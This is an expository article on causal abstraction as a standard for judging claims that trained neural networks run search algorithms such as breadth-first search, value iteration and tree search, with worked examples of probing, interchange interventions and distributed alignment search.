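# Causal abstraction as a standard for claiming that a neural network runs a search algorithm

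## Three search algorithms and the networks said to run them

A search algorithm finds an answer by working through possible paths or moves one step at a time. For example, a route planner searches outward from the starting point, and a chess program plays out moves and replies. Between steps, the algorithm has to store its search state, such as the places it has reached so far or a score for each of them.

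A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. No programmer writes a search into it, but some trained networks do well at mazes, box-pushing puzzles and chess problems, which ordinary programs solve by searching. Several research groups have looked inside such networks and reported something that resembles a search. Causal abstraction is a strict standard for judging these reports. To meet it, a researcher must pair parts of the network with variables of the algorithm, then show that changing a part has the same effect as changing its paired variable.

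The obvious competing explanation is a shortcut heuristic, a rule that often gives the right answer from surface features. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are usually good moves, and a network could learn to play them from their appearance on the board, without working out what happens next.

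The difference matters for generalization and safety. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, trained ordinary image-processing networks to steer around obstacles on grid maps. The networks learned the training maps easily but did poorly on new ones. A purely reactive network could in principle manage without planning if its training data covered every possible map, but that much data is often impractical to collect. On safety, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, point out that an agent may reach its goal in ways that people find hard to anticipate. A network that searches might also be a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself looks for options that score well on an objective it represents internally.

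### Breadth-first search

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and in the graphs here every edge points one way. One small example will do for most purposes:

r → a → b → c → x

s → e → f → h → y

In *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the network's task is to say which of two candidates, x or y, is reachable from the root r. Exactly one of them always is. The network receives the graph as a flat list of edges, followed by the two candidates and the root, so the chains aren't laid out for it.

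Breadth-first search explores the graph in order of distance from the root. It keeps a frontier, the set of nodes it has just reached and will expand next, and a visited set of everything it has reached so far. In each round it follows every edge leading out of the frontier and throws away any node it has already visited. What remains is the new frontier. With the symbols of *MUX* (2026), a paper on reasoning with continuous vectors, F is the frontier, U the visited set and N⁺(F) the set of nodes one edge on from F:

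F(k+1) = N⁺(F(k)) minus U(k)

U(k+1) = U(k) together with F(k+1)

Starting from r, the frontiers are {r}, {a}, {b}, {c} and {x}. The search reaches candidate x after four rounds and never reaches y, so the answer is x.

On a chain, the visited set is unnecessary. But if there were also an edge from c back to a, a search without a visited set would go round the loop forever. The visited set also limits the total work. Demaine, Ku and Solomon show in *Lecture 9* of their MIT algorithms course that, because each node enters at most one frontier, the work grows only in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. Their version also stores each node's distance from the root and its parent (the node the search came from), because they want the shortest path itself. Neither is needed to decide whether a node is reachable. So even for an algorithm this simple, the search state depends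 on what the search is meant to find.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from the goal. It keeps a value map, a number for every state saying how good it is to be there, and improves the whole map in repeated sweeps. In the general form that Tamar and colleagues give, the new value of a state s is

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. On a graph where every move has a certain outcome and only the goal is worth anything, almost all of this drops away. The goal keeps the value 1, every other node starts at 0, and the update is

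V(s) = γ max V(s′)

with the maximum running over the nodes s′ that an edge from s leads to. A node with no outgoing edges, other than the goal, stays at 0.

If x is the goal and γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives c the value 0.9. The second gives b 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the third gives a 0.729, and the fourth gives r 0.6561. Everything on the other chain stays at 0. A positive value at r means that r can reach x, and since 0.6561 is 0.9 to the fourth power, the distance is four steps. If y were the goal, r would stay at 0 after any number of sweeps.

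| Round | Frontier | Visited set | Values above zero (goal x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {r} | {r} | x = 1 |
| 1 | {a} | {r, a} | x = 1, c = 0.9 |
| 2 | {b} | {r, a, b} | x = 1, c = 0.9, b = 0.81 |
| 3 | {c} | {r, a, b, c} | x = 1, c = 0.9, b = 0.81, a = 0.729 |
| 4 | {x} | {r, a, b, c, x} | x = 1, c = 0.9, b = 0.81, a = 0.729, r = 0.6561 |

Values can also change after they first appear. Van Roy (2025), in *Value Iteration*, works through a seven-node road network with a reward of 70 for arriving, minus the distance travelled. After two sweeps the starting node has the value 59, from a two-step route of length 11. The third sweep finds a three-step route of length 10, which raises the value to 60. Van Roy also proves that with a discount factor γ below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error anywhere in the map by at most γ, so the values converge from any starting values.

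Van Roy shows that value iteration can update states one at a time, in any order, as long as it keeps coming back to all of them. On the chain, updating c, then b, then a, then r, and using each new value immediately, produces all the final values in one sweep. Anyone looking for value iteration in a network therefore can't assume that the intermediate maps will look like the table.

### Tree search

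In chess, the search also has to account for an opponent. Tree search starts from the current position and uses a transition model, a rule that gives the position a move leads to, to generate the position after each legal move, then after each reply, and so on. The result is a tree of possible futures. In most interesting games the full tree is far too big to search, so programs stop at some depth and use an evaluation function to estimate how good each final position, or leaf, is. They then pass these scores back up the tree. In the procedure Dyer describes in *Game Playing*, a position where the opponent is to move takes the lowest score among its children, and a position where you are to move takes the highest.

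Suppose you have two moves. The opponent's replies to the first lead to positions scoring 3 and 5, and the replies to the second lead to 2 and 9. The opponent picks the reply that is worst for you, which leaves 3 after the first move and 2 after the second, so you choose the first. A competent opponent will never allow the 9, so averaging the replies (4 for the first move, 5.5 for the second) would lead you to choose the worse move.

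The search state here is the partly built tree, with the scores returned so far. Programs differ in how much of it they have to store. One that explores a single branch at a time can finish the first move, keep only its score, 3, and discard the rest. If it then finds the reply worth 2, it can skip the 9, because the second move is already worse than the first.

### What there is to look at inside a network

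A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, each with 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, or about 49,000 per layer, with no labels showing what they represent.

That network is a transformer, in which positions (squares of a board, or words in a text) exchange information through attention. Each position computes a weight for every position it can draw on, then adds up the information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Other networks are recurrent, meaning that they apply the same layers again to their own earlier activations. Each pass is a recurrent step. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing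 boxes onto targets, and runs its three recurrent layers three times before every move.

Such parts *could* carry out a search. Zhu and colleagues worked out by hand the weights of a two-layer transformer for the reachability task. At each step, it feeds a vector of activations, called a continuous thought, back in as its next input instead of writing out a word. After k steps, this vector is the scaled sum of the vectors for all nodes within k edges of the root. On the two chains, after two steps, it is the sum of the vectors for r, a and b, divided by √3. Attention then selects the edges that start at any of those nodes and adds in the nodes they lead to, which amounts to one round of breadth-first search. The vector holds the visited set, not the frontier.

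They also trained a two-layer network of this kind from scratch. It was almost always right on problems three or four steps long, while a network that wrote out its steps as ordinary text was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Inside the trained network, the vector was most similar to nodes within reach, especially those on the frontier. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proved that training can produce a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and then backtracks. The proof covers a two-layer transformer with a fixed first layer and a specially symmetric set of training graphs.

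A trained network may learn a different algorithm from one that a person would design. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on the way to a goal. Their analysis points to a procedure in which every node stores the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer merges these sets. If each node on the chain starts with its direct successor, r reaches b after one merge and x after two, whereas breadth-first search needs four rounds to reach x. A network trained on plain random graphs, where the goal is usually only a step or two away, did badly when it had to search further.

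The best-known network said to run value iteration was deliberately designed to do so. Tamar and colleagues noticed that one sweep of value iteration over a grid is the same arithmetic as a convolution (a small set of weights applied at every square) followed by taking a maximum, so they built a network that repeats these two steps a fixed number of times. However, the network learns the rewards and transitions it uses for planning, and these may differ from the true ones.

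Jenner and colleagues report only that the chess network looks ahead along a single line of play. They say they did not test whether it compares several lines, which is what they would call search. In the example with two moves, a network could follow one branch down to the 3 without also having the 2 available to compare. They studied the network without the external tree search that its engine, Leela Chess Zero, normally uses. On its own, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the same network handles more than one line, up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies a lot with the position.

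### Reading information out and changing it

A common way to look for a search state is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the player's move two turns later, counting the opponent's reply as a turn. On puzzles that had a single best line and that the network had solved, the probe predicted the target square correctly 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe alone does not account for the 92%.

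Probing shows that the information is in the network, but it can't show whether the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates why with a tiny network that adds three numbers. One internal unit computes the sum of the first two numbers, a second computes the sum of all three, and a third copies the third number. The output depends only on the second unit. When the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe on the first unit always recovers the sum of the first two numbers, but setting that unit to 100 leaves the output at 6. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

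Something similar happens in real networks. Geiger and colleagues examined BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Using probes, they found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they tested. But when they changed the activations, only a few locations affected the answer in the right way.

Intervening on a network means changing its activations and observing the output, and it gives evidence that probing can't. Taufeeque and colleagues switched off 59 parts of the Sokoban network that seemed to hold its plans, and the share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Switching off 37 other parts lowered it by 10.5 points. The gap stayed large when they switched off only 37 of the plan parts. But switching parts off mostly shows that they matter, and a network can fail for many reasons.

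A more informative experiment substitutes a different search state and checks for a specific new answer. On the two chains, you could run a network from root r for two rounds, find the activations that supposedly hold the frontier {b}, and overwrite them with the ones the same network produces from root s, where the frontier would be {f}. If the network uses those activations as its frontier, the answer should switch from x to y.

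## Agreeing on answers and running the same algorithm

A network that always picks the reachable candidate has solved the reachability problem. Saying that it runs breadth-first search is a further claim about the steps it takes to find that candidate. The vision scientist David Marr gave the standard account of how these two claims differ.

### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, explains his three levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because only addition fits what we expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The second level is the representation and algorithm the register uses. It might hold prices as decimal digits and add them from the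 right, carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. The third level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as a register built from wires and transistors.

The representation matters because it makes some information easy to get and other information hard to get. In decimal notation you can see at a glance whether a number is a power of 10 but not whether it is a power of 2, and in binary the reverse is true. Similarly, a value map and a visited set that grows outward from the root are each enough to decide whether the root can reach the goal, but only the value map makes it easy to find the next move toward the goal, which is to the neighbor with the highest value.

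"This network runs breadth-first search" is a claim at the second level. The top level describes only the network's picking the candidate that the root can reach, and the third describes the computer chips. The network's layers and attention fall between the second and third levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) sets out an earlier version of the scheme with four levels. The layers and attention fit naturally into its level for mechanisms such as adders and memories, which is below the algorithm and above the individual transistors.

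Scoring a network's answers tests the top-level claim. Suppose every puzzle consists of two five-node chains like the ones from r and s, with ten names shuffled among the ten places. Suppose also that whoever wrote the puzzles always listed the root's chain first, edge by edge. That gives 10! = 3,628,800 puzzles, ignoring the order of the two candidates. Here are three programs that get all of them right:

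- A lookup table stores the answer to each puzzle.
- A shortcut heuristic picks whichever candidate appears first in the edge list. It never follows an edge.
- Breadth-first search follows the edges out from the root.

Only the search has a frontier that you could swap to change its answer. The table has no intermediate steps, and the heuristic only tracks its position in the list. If you list the other chain first, the heuristic is wrong every time and the table has no matching entry, while the search is unaffected.

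It can still be hard to separate a lookup table from a step-by-step procedure. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, describe a tree of 63 yes-or-no tests. One program runs six of them, choosing each according to the results so far. Another runs all 63 at once and looks up the combination of results in an enormous table. Between these two is a series of programs that run the first k tests at once, use a table for those, and continue step by step. Increasing k by one seems to change only the bookkeeping, yet the programs at the two ends of the series seem to be different algorithms. A network could also fall between the two ends, by memorizing the first few steps of a search and computing the rest.

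### When two procedures count as one algorithm

Blass and colleagues argue that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version takes remainders. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 48 becomes 30, then 12, and so on. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 48 is 6 away from 54, which is 3 × 18, this version reaches 6 in its first step, without producing 12.

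People call all three the Euclidean algorithm, even though their intermediate results differ. Whether they should count as one algorithm depends on the purpose. Someone writing software for a small device may care about running time or memory, while a mathematician extending the method to polynomials cares about the idea behind it. So Blass and colleagues expect different purposes to produce different notions of sameness. Later proposals have mostly tried to accommodate this. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) looks for a family of definitions that each capture sameness to some degree. A newer paper, also called *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs.

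The problem comes up directly with search. Take graphs where every move has a certain outcome and all edges count the same. Let d be the number of edges on the shortest route from a node s to the goal. If each sweep of value iteration updates all the nodes at once, then after k sweeps

V(s) = γ^d if d ≤ k, and 0 otherwise.

Before the first sweep, only the goal has a nonzero value, γ⁰ = 1, so the formula holds for k = 0. Suppose it holds after k sweeps, and let s be any node other than the goal, at distance d. Among the nodes that s leads to, the closest to the goal is at distance d − 1. If d − 1 ≤ k, that node has the value γ^(d−1), the highest among them, so s gets the value γ · γ^(d−1) = γ^d. If d − 1 > k, all the nodes that s leads to are still at 0, so s stays at 0. The formula therefore holds after k + 1 sweeps.

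A breadth-first search can start at the goal, follow edges in reverse, and label each node with the round in which it reaches that node. After k rounds, every node within k edges of the goal has its distance as a label. You can convert these labels into the values, or the values into the labels, after any round. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.729 means a distance of 3, a value of 0 means that the search hasn't reached the node yet, and the current frontier is the set of nodes whose value is exactly γ^k.

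The direction of the search matters, because after one round a forward search from r has reached a, while the value map has reached c. Value iteration also does more work, since it recalculates every node in every sweep, while breadth-first search only works outward from its frontier. But someone who looked only at what a network stores after each step could not tell value iteration from backward breadth-first search.

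Edge costs separate them. Suppose one route from r to the goal g has two edges, costing 1 and 5, and another has three edges, costing 1 each:

r → p → g (1 + 5 = 6)

r → u → v → g (1 + 1 + 1 = 3)

Breadth-first search looks for the route with the fewest edges, so it labels r with a distance of 2, takes the route through p and never revises the label. Value iteration with costs sets each node's value to the negative of the lowest route cost found so far, and revises it when it finds a lower one. In Van Roy's road network, r has the value −6 after two sweeps and −3 after the third.

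If a network has only handled graphs with equal edge costs, saying that it runs value iteration may go beyond what anyone has checked. Such a claim has to state its level of detail by specifying which variables the network is supposed to compute, by what rule, and on which inputs. "On graphs with equal edge costs, the network works out each node's distance to the goal, one edge further at every recurrent step" is true of both value iteration and breadth-first search. To say that the network runs value iteration in particular, you would also have to show that its values respond to costs in the right way, or that it recalculates nodes that breadth-first search would not.

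### The clock and the pizza

The best-known evidence that trained networks can reach the same answers by different algorithms comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Earlier work had found that a network of this type places the numbers on a circle, adds the angles of the two inputs and reads off the answer, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. They found that a similar network, whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight, used a different algorithm.

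This second network also placed the numbers on a circle, but took the midpoint between the two inputs. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in, which is why the method is called "pizza". The midpoint doesn't identify the sum when the inputs are opposite each other, because it is then always at the center. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

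The weakness shows up in the formulas. A network gives each possible answer c a score and picks the highest. For inputs a and b, the two algorithms compute

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score shrinks as the inputs get closer to being opposite. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues cut the pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

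They also measured how far the score for the correct answer depended on the gap between the inputs, on a scale where 0 means it depends on nothing else and 1 means the gap is irrelevant. The pizza network got 0.17 and the clock network 0.85, though both gave the right answer every time. In the pizza network with one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Many networks fitted neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

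A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and several circles together single one out. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two implementations of breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the nodes in a linked list or a queue.

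*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by an overlapping group. They downloaded the networks from the 2023 study and looked at whole groups of neurons together. The supposed clock network contained the same filled disc of midpoints as the pizza network. When they trained hundreds more networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this measure. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They assume that each first-layer neuron adds a wave that depends on one input to a wave that depends on the other, which they and others have found to be a good approximation.

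This hasn't settled how people use the terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to multiplication, still presents the clock and the pizza as two algorithms for one task, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still takes the clock to be how the standard network works. The 2023 study is weaker evidence for different algorithms than it first seemed. Its measurements did distinguish the two networks, but whether the networks run different algorithms depends on the level of description. At the level of the shapes inside the network, they now appear to run the same one.

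This dispute doesn't arise for networks built by hand, because their algorithms are known. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to detect duplicates. They turned each procedure into 100 different transformers, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the activations. Their similarity score, which is close to 1 when two networks share a procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. So networks that give nearly identical answers can differ internally to varying degrees.

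### Is behavior on new inputs enough?

If the network copes with new kinds of graph, such as ones with longer chains, shuffled lists and added loops, it is probably not using a lookup table or a crude shortcut. For many practical purposes, the differences between the algorithms that are still possible may not matter. Behavior can also provide evidence about which algorithm is running. Marr points out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio used experiments on human perception to reject their first algorithm for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes, and to support their second.

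Response times can also be evidence of which algorithm is running. In an experiment by Shepard and Metzler that Marr describes, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time they took rose in proportion to the angle between the two views, which suggested that they were turning the object step by step in their minds, though Marr calls this interpretation controversial. This kind of evidence is mostly unavailable for neural networks, because a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation for a two-step problem as for a ten-step one.

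The more basic limit is that answers cannot distinguish procedures that agree on every input. Value iteration and the backward search, for example, give the same answers when they only report reachability on graphs with equal edges. When procedures disagree on some inputs, you have to find those inputs, which requires some idea of the alternatives. In the chain puzzles, you would only think of changing the order of the list if you suspected that the order mattered.

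Tests also cover only a small sample of the inputs a network might face. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give this as the main reason to want an algorithm in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answers for the two pairs are the same. If the child does the last task by comparing those answers, you can predict that the child will also succeed when arrows replace the faces. They cite experiments in which variables found inside language models helped to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task. But they expect such predictions to work only when the variables correspond to parts that the network relies on, because a loose enough matching can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

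## Causal abstraction and the interchange test

Causal abstraction restricts the matching by treating both the algorithm and the network as causal models.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. Breadth-first search on the two chains is a causal model. Its inputs are the list of edges, the root and the two candidates. Its intermediate variables are the visited sets and the frontiers, where F(k) is the frontier after k rounds. Its output is whichever candidate appears in a frontier first. A network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and rules determined by its weights.

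An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Suppose you set F(1) to {e} on the two chains, although r actually leads to a. The search computes the later frontiers from F(1) and the unchanged edges, so they become {f}, {h} and {y}, and the answer changes from x to y.

People who study brains or economies can rarely intervene on them precisely. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers can measure and change every activation in a neural network exactly, so they can hold claims about its structure to a much higher standard.

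### Exact transformation and constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail describe the same system. They called the relation exact transformation. In the notation of the 2025 paper on computational explanation by Geiger and colleagues, the condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network (the low-level model), and H is the algorithm (the high-level model). L_i is the network with an intervention i in place. Run computes the values of all the variables. The function τ translates a full set of network values into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

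You can therefore get from i to a set of algorithm values in two ways. You can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or you can translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The condition holds if the two routes agree for every intervention in the set you are considering. If one intervention fixes everything that another does and more, the same must also be true of their translations under ω.

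Exact transformation doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. For example, τ could compute every frontier from all the activations at once. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) develops stricter notions, ending with constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern call it the cleanest, but expect the weaker notions to suit some applications better. Constructive abstraction divides the network's variables into non-overlapping cells, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover cell that the comparison ignores. Each paired cell has its own function for converting its activations into a value of the algorithm's variable. These functions determine τ and ω, so you can't choose them separately to make the match work.

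Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small handmade network for the same-or-different task from their example of the child. There are four inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. The first layer of the network contains the units

max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

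and two similar units for the other pair. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the first two units both hold 0. Otherwise one of them holds 1. These two units form the cell for "the first pair matches", and the cell's function gives yes if they are equal and no if they differ. It doesn't matter which of the two holds the 1, since the algorithm doesn't record which input was larger. The four units of the second layer go in the leftover cell.

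### Re-expressing the activations first

In trained networks, one neuron often contributes to several variables, so no grouping of whole neurons will separate them. Abstraction under translation handles this by first applying an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, and then grouping those coordinates into cells.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with just two internal units. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

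h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for the inputs (1, 1). If we run it on (0, 1) but copy in the value of h₁ from a run on (1, 1), h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the answer remains "false". If h₁ stood for the first input, copying in its value would have had the same effect as changing that input from 0 to 1, and the answer should have become "true".

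If you rotate the two units back by 20 degrees, you get exactly x₁ and x₂. If you then copy x₁ from the run on (1, 1) and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88, so the answer is "true". The network does keep the two inputs separate, but the first attempt failed because of the choice of coordinates.

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues brought constructive abstraction into work on neural networks. They proposed writing down an algorithm, searching for the parts of the network that might hold its variables, and testing those parts with interventions. The 2023 paper added rotations, and *Causal Abstraction* extended the theory to any invertible alignment map. This required a broader kind of intervention that can replace part of what a group of neurons holds while the rest still depends on the input.

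Causal abstraction has several definitions, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, say there is no consensus on which one suits which situation. They show that the main definitions are special cases of a single scheme, and propose a stricter kind of constructive abstraction, in which each rule of the algorithm has to correspond to a specific arrangement of network parts. For a search, that would mean finding the parts that expand the frontier as well as the parts that hold it.

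### One interchange on the two chains

Applying these definitions directly would require a function that converts activations into frontiers, which would be hard to write for a real network. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking activations from the network's run on another input. For example, you don't need to know what the activations for {e} look like if you have a graph on which the frontier is {e}.

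Take the two chains as the base input. The source input is the same except that r leads to e and s leads to a:

base: r → a → b → c → x and s → e → f → h → y

source: r → e → f → h → y and s → a → b → c → x

The base and source inputs both have root r and candidates x and y. For the algorithm, you run the search on the source, record the frontier after one round, and copy it into the base run at the same point.

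| Round | Source run | Base run | Base run with the source frontier copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {r} | {r} | {r} |
| 1 | {e} | {a} | {e} |
| 2 | {f} | {b} | {f} |
| 3 | {h} | {c} | {h} |
| 4 | {y} | {x} | {y} |
| Answer | y | x | y |

You run the network on the source and record the activations in the cell paired with F(1). You then run it on the base, overwrite that cell with the recorded activations at the same point, and let the run finish. The network matches the algorithm on this interchange if it outputs y. If it outputs x, the cell may not hold the frontier, or the network may have another copy of it elsewhere.

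A match on this pair is still weak evidence, because y is also the answer to the source. If the network had worked out the final answer in its first step and stored it in the cell, copying the cell would carry over y, and the network would pass the test without having a frontier.

A different source rules out the possibility that the cell stores only the final answer. In this source, r → e → f → h → x and s → a → b → c → y, so the last edges are swapped as well. The frontier after one round is still {e}, but the source's answer is now x, the same as the base's. Copying {e} into the base run still leads to y, because e leads to y in the base graph. If the cell stored only the final answer, copying it would leave the network's output at x.

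### Interchange intervention accuracy

To score an alignment, you repeat the interchange for many pairs of inputs and count the matches. For a variable X of the algorithm, paired with a cell C of the network, and a set of n inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [ N(b; C ← s) = A(b; X ← s) ]

The sums run over all base inputs b and all source inputs s. N(b; C ← s) is the network's answer on b when C has the activations it gets on s, and A(b; X ← s) is the algorithm's answer on b when X has the value it gets on s. The square bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the bracket is 1 if the network's ordinary answer matches the algorithm's. If you swap two variables at once, each from its own source, the sum runs over triples of inputs and you divide by n³.

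The score depends heavily on which inputs you use. Suppose the only inputs are the base and the first source above, which gives four pairs. A cell that has no effect on the network's answer matches on the two pairs where b and s are the same and fails on the other two, so it scores 50%. More generally, if the network solves every puzzle, a cell with no effect matches whenever the swap leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged, so if 90% of swaps do that, it scores 90%.

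In the 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues therefore marked the pairs of inputs for which the swap changes the algorithm's answer, and required at least one such pair in any set of inputs they counted as a success. Because they didn't expect a perfect match on a real task, they sampled 1,000 sentence pairs that BERT had classified correctly, tried all million swaps, and looked for the largest subset within which every swap worked in both directions.

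### Learning the rotation

An alignment search that tests one location at a time can easily miss the right one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the early work, because researchers who test the wrong alignments may fail to find structure that is there. A layer with 768 activations has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible groups of neurons, even without counting rotations.

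Distributed alignment search, from the 2023 paper, learns a rotation by the same kind of trial and adjustment that trains a network. To look for F(1) in one layer of a network, you would go through these steps:

1. Choose how many of the layer's rotated coordinates to assign to F(1), and start from an arbitrary rotation.
2. Pick a base and a source, and do the interchange on the algorithm. Its answer is the target.
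3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the layer's activations from each run.
4. Copy the coordinates assigned to F(1) from the source to the base, rotate the result back, and finish the base run.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network gives the target answer a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for many pairs, then measure the IIA.

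Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained on the same-or-different task, with a fresh set of objects to compare. They assigned half of the rotated coordinates of a 16-neuron layer to each of the two intermediate variables, and reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. The best grouping of whole neurons they found by brute force scored 60%, and the grouping closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. A rival algorithm that gives the same answers, but whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, never scored above 55%, where chance is 50%. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they don't show how well the alignments would do on new pairs.

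Their second experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead. They trained BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and looked for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. They found one in the ninth layer with an IIA of 100%. But a further learned rotation split its coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word. The coordinates held the two words, from which the network could work out the relation later. In the same-or-different network, a similar attempt to find the first object inside the variable for "the first pair matches" failed, which suggests that this network had computed the match.

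The same thing could happen with a search. A cell that passes the interchange test as the next frontier might instead hold the current frontier and the edges that leave it, before the network has combined them. Swapping the cell would still change the answer as predicted.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied the method to networks with random weights, which answered at chance. In small networks, the best rotation did no better than chance. But the IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains many accidental mechanisms that the search for a rotation can find. Rotations are also a fairly restricted kind of alignment map, and more flexible maps can match a network to far more algorithms.

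### What ablation, patching and scrubbing can refute

Interchange interventions are one of several ways to test a claim by changing activations. Suppose the claim is that a certain cell holds the frontier after round 1, which is {a} on the two chains. These tests differ in what they put in the cell and in how specific a prediction they check.

| Test | What goes into the cell | Answer if the claim is right |
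|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zeros, average activations, or activations from a random input | No particular answer, but more mistakes overall |
| Causal scrubbing | Activations from another graph whose first frontier is also {a} | Still x |
| Interchange intervention | Activations from a graph whose first frontier is {e} | y |

Ablation removes the information in a part of the network, as when Taufeeque and colleagues switched off parts of the Sokoban network. If the network does just as well without that part, that counts against the claim that it relies on it. *Causal Abstraction* expresses an ablation as a causal model whose only variables are the input, the output, and a switch for whether the part is working. No variable stands for the search frontier, so an ablation can't contradict a claim about the frontier's value.

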